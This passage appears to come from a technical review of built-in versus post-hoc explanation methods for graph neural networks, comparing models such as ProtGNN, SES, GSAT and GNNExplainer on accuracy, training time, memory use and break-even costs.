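Tuning is harder to compare because studies handle it differently. Dai and Wang tuned the competing models with a grid search. Huang and colleagues gave SES and all the competing models the same learning rate and layer size, which may not be fair, since one design may need different settings from another. Node features can also affect accuracy, and may be why ProtGNN performed at chance level on BA-2Motifs in one study and perfectly in another.

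GSAT may also be more accurate than the table shows, because Groß and colleagues could not always reproduce its published accuracy. They report two F1 scores for the GIN on the digits, 86 where they compare accuracy and 89 to 90 where they compare explanations. With the higher score, the B-cos network's lead over the GIN shrinks from 7 points to 3 or 4, and GSAT's 3-point lead disappears.

SES gains 3.0 to 4.5 points over the GCN on all four data sets, the most consistent improvement in the table. But SES gets a second phase of training that the GCN doesn't, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the explanations caused the gain. The proper control is a GCN with the same second phase, but with randomly chosen neighbours in place of the highly weighted ones. Huang and colleagues also choose which nodes to push away partly by whether their labels differ. If they used the labels of test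 nodes for this, it would inflate the accuracy.

### Which labels should cost accuracy?

If a motif determines the label, a network that selects a subgraph can discard the rest of the graph without losing accuracy. Results on synthetic tasks are consistent with this. Groß and colleagues tested the GIN, GSAT and the B-cos network on BA-2Motifs, and all three had a perfect F1. They also built a harder set of molecules with nine classes, defined by which halogen a benzene ring carries and where its two halogen atoms are. The GIN and the B-cos network again had a perfect F1, and GSAT scored 97 with a standard deviation of 5.

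The digits are a similar case, because the background carries no information about which digit is shown. GSAT beat the GIN by 2 points in Azzolin and colleagues' tests and by at most 3 in Groß and colleagues'. Learning to ignore the background may have helped GSAT.

Labels that depend on counts should be harder to predict, especially with prototypes. Suppose graphs of red and blue nodes belong to class "red" if most nodes are red, and a graph's embedding is its red count followed by its blue count. A graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes is at a squared distance of 4,212 from a "red" prototype at (6, 4) but only 800 from a "blue" prototype at (40, 60), so under ProtGNN's similarity formula it matches the wrong class better. An ordinary final layer can just compare the two counts. ProtGNN's backbone could learn embeddings that ignore the size of the graph, but an ordinary final layer doesn't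 need them.

On this colour task, with graphs of 10 to 100 nodes, Azzolin and colleagues found that the subgraph-selecting networks GSAT and SMGNN reached 99% accuracy, the same as a plain GIN. A selector that receives the whole graph can do the counting itself and pass on a fragment that encodes the result, as described in the previous section. This makes the explanation worse, but the accuracy figures don't show it.

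A stricter test on the AIDS data, where counting the atoms is enough to predict the label, produced a large loss in F1. Azzolin and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that summing the features would count the atoms, and penalised large weights much more heavily. The GIN's F1 fell to 85, while GISST, GSAT and SMGNN fell to between 68 and 70. The two-channel versions stayed at 99 by using their counting channel, with a rule like "at most about 13 atoms". Their averages leave out the one or two runs in ten for each model where the network did not rely on that channel. Without the heavy penalty, the single-channel networks had matched the GIN, so a label based on counts doesn't always lead to a loss.

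PATTERN also fits the expectation. Its graphs are dense and consist of groups of nodes that link to one another at different rates, and the task is to classify nodes by the structure around them. GSAT scored an F1 of 43, against 69 for the GIN. One possible reason is that GSAT drops edges at random during training, which would blur evidence spread over many edges. The B-cos network, which keeps every edge, tied with the GIN.

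The results on real molecules are less clear. On MUTAG, which researchers usually treat as a motif task, the selecting networks scored 2 or 3 points below the GIN. GSAT lost 2 points on NCI1 and 4 on MolHIV. The labels in these datasets are for activity against cancer cells and HIV, respectively, which could depend on many different structures, and nobody has verified explanations for either dataset.

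### Larger and harder data sets

The strongest evidence that built-in explanations reduce accuracy is the B-cos network's 8-point loss on NCI1 in Groß and colleagues' 2026 results. That gap is about eight standard errors over five runs. NCI1 has 4,110 compounds, so a test set of one tenth has about 410, over 20 times as many as MUTAG's. On the larger MolHIV, the gap of 6 points is about four standard errors.

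This loss probably comes from restricting what each unit can compute, since a B-cos network uses every atom and so discards no part of the molecule. On NCI1, raising the exponent *B* from 1, where the units are linear, to 2 increased the validation F1 from 58 to 70, and raising *B* further reduced F1 slightly. A built-in explanation can therefore lower accuracy by restricting how a model computes, even when the model receives the whole input. The information argument at the start of this section doesn't account for this.

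Ordinary test sets may also hide a benefit of built-in explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks on the colour graphs and tested them on graphs from a different random generator. The GIN's accuracy fell from 99% to 87%, while both two-channel networks stayed at 100%. For the task that combines a ring with red nodes, they tested on graphs with up to 250 nodes, more than any in training. The GIN's accuracy fell from 96% to 61%, while the two-channel networks reached 87% and 93%. The two-channel networks had learned something close to the true rule, which also holds for larger graphs.

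In a third task, a planted shape determined the class and the graph around it changed. The two-channel networks did better than the GIN in one of the two shifts, but in the other they reached 49% and 43% while the GIN reached 64%. Azzolin and colleagues think this happened because models trained without protection against such changes are unstable.

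## How much time and memory do built-in explanations cost?

A network that explains itself usually takes longer to train than a black-box model, and some designs also need more memory. Explaining a black-box model afterwards adds nothing to the model's original training, but it takes time for every explanation or, with PGExplainer, for one extra round of training. Which approach is more efficient therefore depends largely on how many explanations someone wants.

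### Training ProtGNN on BBBP

Zhang and colleagues timed the training of four models on BBBP with a GCN backbone, using one Tesla V100 graphics processor (GPU):

| Model | Training time | Relative to the plain GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 177.9 s | 1 |
| ProtGNN | 506.3 s | 2.8 |
| ProtGNN+ | 632.7 s | 3.6 |
| ProtGNN+ with tree search instead of the edge network | over 2 hours | over 40 |

ProtGNN takes 328 s longer than the GCN, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase largely to projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a real subgraph. BBBP has about 1,630 training molecules, and each is a candidate for the five prototypes of its class, so a complete projection needs about 8,200 tree searches. Even if training included only one projection, 328 s would allow 40 ms per search. A search follows 20 routes, each with about 19 removals for an average molecule, and can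 score up to ten subgraphs at each step, so 40 ms seems too short. The program probably searched only some of the training molecules, in which case a complete projection would take longer than the table suggests.

ProtGNN+ adds another 126 s, mostly for the small network that selects edges, which starts training after epoch 200. If training ran for all 500 epochs, that is 0.42 s for each of the last 300, slightly more than an epoch of the plain GCN (0.36 s). The extra work includes running the backbone on ten weighted subgraphs of each molecule. These figures are approximate, because early stopping may have ended the runs at different epochs and Zhang and colleagues give a single time for each model.

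In the slowest version, tree search also selects the subgraphs during training. It runs for every molecule and all ten prototypes in each epoch, which adds up to 4.9 million searches over the maximum of 300 epochs. Eight complete projections would need 65,000. If each search took the same time, 328 s of searching for projection would correspond to almost seven hours of searching during training.

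With a fixed number of routes, the work of a tree search grows more slowly with graph size than the exponential rate Zhang and colleagues describe, although the number of subgraphs to choose from does grow exponentially. Going from 24 atoms to 48 raises the number of removals per route from 19 to 43, on larger subgraphs, which is roughly four times the work. The search then covers a much smaller share of the candidates, so larger graphs may also lead to worse prototypes. The edge network scores each bond separately with the same 25,169 weights, so doubling the number of bonds only doubles its work.

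### Timings by other researchers

GraphOracle, which compares graphs with subgraphs collected in advance, was designed partly to avoid this search. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* reports that GraphOracle ran at least 2.07 times faster than four other methods that explain whole classes, including ProtGNN and PGIB. On BA-2Motifs, the next fastest was GLGExplainer, a post-hoc method that took 12.76 times as long as GraphOracle. ProtGNN and PGIB took even longer, which the paper attributes to their prototype search during training.

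These are a competitor's measurements, and the conditions differed. ProtGNN's projections started at epoch 50, which allows ten instead of eight. GraphOracle trained for at most 200 epochs, while ProtGNN's original settings allow 500, so the search may not account for the whole gap.

Searching for subgraphs is also slow when the model is in use. Proszewska and Siddharth timed the extraction of explanations from a trained ProtGNN. SHAPExplainer, which relies on the subgraphs that ProtGNN samples from the input, took 21.56 s on MUTAG and 47.44 s on BA-2Motifs. GNNExplainer took 0.07 s and 0.06 s on the same networks. Getting an explanation from a built-in design can therefore take hundreds of times longer than with a post-hoc method if the design has to search each input for the matching part. ProtGNN+ uses an edge network to avoid this search.

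The order was reversed for the kernel network KerGNN. SHAPExplainer uses the responses that KerGNN has already computed and took 0.01 s on MUTAG, while GNNExplainer took 1.30 s. General-purpose explainers change the whole graph, so a kernel network has to divide it into neighbourhoods again.

### Explaining every node in Cora

Huang and colleagues compared how long it takes to explain a GCN's predictions for all 2,708 nodes in Cora, using an RTX 3090, a newer GPU than the V100. The table includes GraphLIME, a post-hoc method that finds important node features by fitting a simpler model around each node.

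| Method | Type | Time for all nodes | Average per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | post-hoc | 590 s | 0.22 s |
| GraphLIME | post-hoc | 264 s | 0.10 s |
| SE-GNN | built-in, including training | 92 s | 0.03 s |
| PGExplainer | post-hoc | 73 s | 0.03 s |
| SES | built-in, including training | 4.3 s | 0.002 s |

SES is fast because it learns the weights of all links and features together while it trains the GNN. The 4.3 s covers only the first of its two training phases. The second phase, which improves accuracy, brings the total to 10.8 s, still far less time than any other method in the table. SES's designers ran this test, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

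The time also depends on how densely the nodes are linked. PolBlogs has about half as many nodes as Cora but nearly twice as many links, and SES took 9.1 s to explain it. SES took 34 s to explain the much larger Coauthor CS, and the full training took 90 s. In the second phase, one step chooses which nodes to pull together and which to push apart. The designers' formula implies that this step should take about 13 times as long with 10,000 nodes as with 1,000, but the measured time rose 47-fold, from 0.045 s to 2.11 s.

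The Cora comparison gives no time for ProtGNN's explanations of nodes because Huang and colleagues left ProtGNN out, saying that it cannot construct explanatory subgraphs for node classification. Zhang and colleagues say that ProtGNN's design extends to this task, so the objection may be about the published program and not the design.

### Memory

Huang and colleagues say that SES and SE-GNN need more memory than GNNExplainer and GraphLIME because the post-hoc methods work on one node at a time. They give no measurements and leave the problem to future work.

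In the equations of SES, the mask for links is a table with a row and a column for every node, which could account for some of the memory use. At four bytes per entry, the full table takes 29 MB for Cora and 1.3 GB for Coauthor CS, not counting anything else stored during training. Most entries are zero because the mask covers only nodes within a few steps of each other, so a program that stores only the nonzero entries would need much less memory.

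ProtGNN's ten prototypes of 128 numbers and its edge network add only about 100 KB of permanent storage. Training ProtGNN+ takes more memory because it stores the backbone's intermediate results for ten weighted copies of each molecule, so a batch of 100 molecules could need as much space as 1,000 ordinary ones. That should be manageable for molecules of 24 atoms but could matter for large graphs. Zhang and colleagues do not report memory use.

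### What post-hoc explanations cost

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction, running the GNN 100 to 300 times per explanation. Nerini and colleagues measured 0.87 s per explanation for node classification, four times the figure for Cora. Gradient methods that need only one pass through the network took about 0.01 s.

SubgraphX is probably much slower, although none of these three comparisons timed it. With its published settings, the first of its 20 routes through a 24-atom molecule scores about 200 subgraphs if it continues down to five atoms. Each score is an average over 100 samples, and each sample requires two runs of the GNN, so the first route takes about 40,000 runs. Later routes reuse some of these scores.

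PGExplainer pays most of its cost once, during its own training, and very little for each further graph.

Models that use attention can be explained with less computation. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAtt, which calculates explanations directly from the attention weights of a trained network such as a GAT. For each edge, GAtt finds every route by which the edge's information reaches the node being classified, multiplies the attention weights along each route, and adds up the results. In the paper's example, an edge has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the first. Its information from the first layer then passes through another weight of 0.25, so the edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

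GAtt needs no training and has no settings. Shin and colleagues report that it was up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer when explaining 10,000 nodes. But it needs memory to store products of the attention tables, and these products have more nonzero entries as the network gets deeper because each layer connects more distant nodes.

### When does ProtGNN+ pay for itself?

ProtGNN+ takes 455 s longer to train than a plain GCN on BBBP. If a post-hoc explanation takes *t* seconds, the two routes cost the same after *n* explanations:

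$$n = \frac{632.7 - 177.9}{t} \approx \frac{455}{t}$$

With GNNExplainer's 0.22 s per node on Cora, *n* is about 2,090. BBBP has 2,039 molecules, so ProtGNN+ would roughly break even once someone had explained every molecule in the data set. Other measured times give very different answers:

| Post-hoc method | Measured on | Seconds per explanation | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | GIN, MUTAG (Proszewska and Siddharth) | 0.89 | about 510 |
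| GNNExplainer | GCN and GAT, nodes (Nerini and colleagues) | 0.87 | about 520 |
| GNNExplainer | GCN, Cora nodes (Huang and colleagues) | 0.22 | about 2,090 |
| GNNExplainer | GIN, MUTAG (Proszewska and Siddharth) | 0.02 | about 23,000 |
| Input × gradient | GCN and GAT, nodes (Nerini and colleagues) | 0.01 | about 45,000 |

The MUTAG rows are the closest to BBBP because they also concern whole molecules. Their break-even points hold if the published times are for one graph. If the times cover several graphs, the break-even points are even higher.

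PGExplainer may never take long enough to reach the break-even point of 455 s. It explained all of Cora in 73 s, and further explanations take little time. SES breaks even with GNNExplainer very quickly. Its entire training on Cora takes 10.8 s, about as long as 50 GNNExplainer explanations, even without subtracting the time that a plain GCN would have needed.

The calculation for ProtGNN+ combines training times from one GPU with explanation times from others, and none of the explanation times come from BBBP. It also leaves out prediction time. ProtGNN+ runs its backbone eleven times per molecule, once on the whole graph and once for each of the ten selected subgraphs, whether or not anyone looks at the explanation. Suppose one run takes 0.1 ms and a company screens a million molecules. The ten extra runs per molecule then add 1,000 s, and the break-even point against GNNExplainer on Cora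 rises from 2,090 explanations to about 6,700. If the company wants explanations only for the 500 most promising compounds, explaining afterwards takes much less time in total.

The break-even estimate also leaves out repeated runs of GNNExplainer. The method can give different answers on the same input, so Nerini and colleagues say users need to run it several times before relying on the result. Five runs per prediction would lower the break-even point from 2,090 predictions to about 420, which favours ProtGNN+.

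These amounts are all small for a data set like BBBP. The additional training takes less than eight minutes, which hardly matters to a chemist who may spend months on one compound, though tuning can take far longer.

### More settings to tune

ProtGNN has about a dozen settings that a plain GNN lacks, including the number of prototypes per class, the weights of the three extra loss terms, the limits on the tree search and the timing of projection. ProtGNN+ adds a size budget for the selected subgraphs, a penalty for exceeding it and a warm-up period. Testing every combination of three values each for the number of prototypes, the three loss weights and the size budget takes 243 training runs. At 632.7 s per run, this takes about 43 hours, the time GNNExplainer would need for 700,000 explanations at its Cora speed.

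Few people would run the full grid, and the published values are a reasonable starting point. On BBBP and Graph-Twitter, accuracy rose steeply as Zhang and colleagues added prototypes, then levelled off at about five per class. Going from five to ten prototypes per class would double the number of searches and selected subgraphs for little gain in accuracy. The published weights for the cluster and separation costs worked best on BBBP, but other data may need different ones.

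Results for other designs suggest that good settings often don't transfer between datasets. SES did better with a small neighbourhood around each node on CiteSeer, while a larger one worked well on Cora. GraphOracle has a setting that balances classification against clear explanations. Within a range of 0.85 to 0.99, the best value was 0.87 on BA-2Motifs and 0.98 on a network of hospital contacts. GraphOracle's designers searched ranges that contain at least 43,200 combinations of settings. Their speed comparison covers the time from collecting subgraphs to producing explanations, so it does not include this search.

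Post-hoc methods have settings too, such as GNNExplainer's penalties and subgraph size, but a user can change these after training and see the result in seconds, without affecting the model's predictions.

### Replacing a model already in use

If a company already has a trained GCN, switching to ProtGNN+ takes the full 632.7 s, because the 177.9 s spent training the GCN can't be recovered. The break-even point against GNNExplainer on Cora then rises to about 2,900 explanations. The company also needs the original training data or an equivalent, which it may not have if it bought the model.

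Checking the new model is likely to take more effort than training it. Two models that are each right about 85% of molecules can disagree on as many as 30% of them if their mistakes fall on different molecules. An equally accurate model could therefore lead to different decisions, and a company that has tested its GCN against laboratory results would have to repeat those tests. None of the timing studies covered here measures this effort.

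Each time new data arrives, ProtGNN+ has to repeat its longer training, including the projections. PGExplainer also has to train again, because it learned from the old network's embeddings. GNNExplainer, GAtt and the gradient methods can start explaining the updated model immediately.
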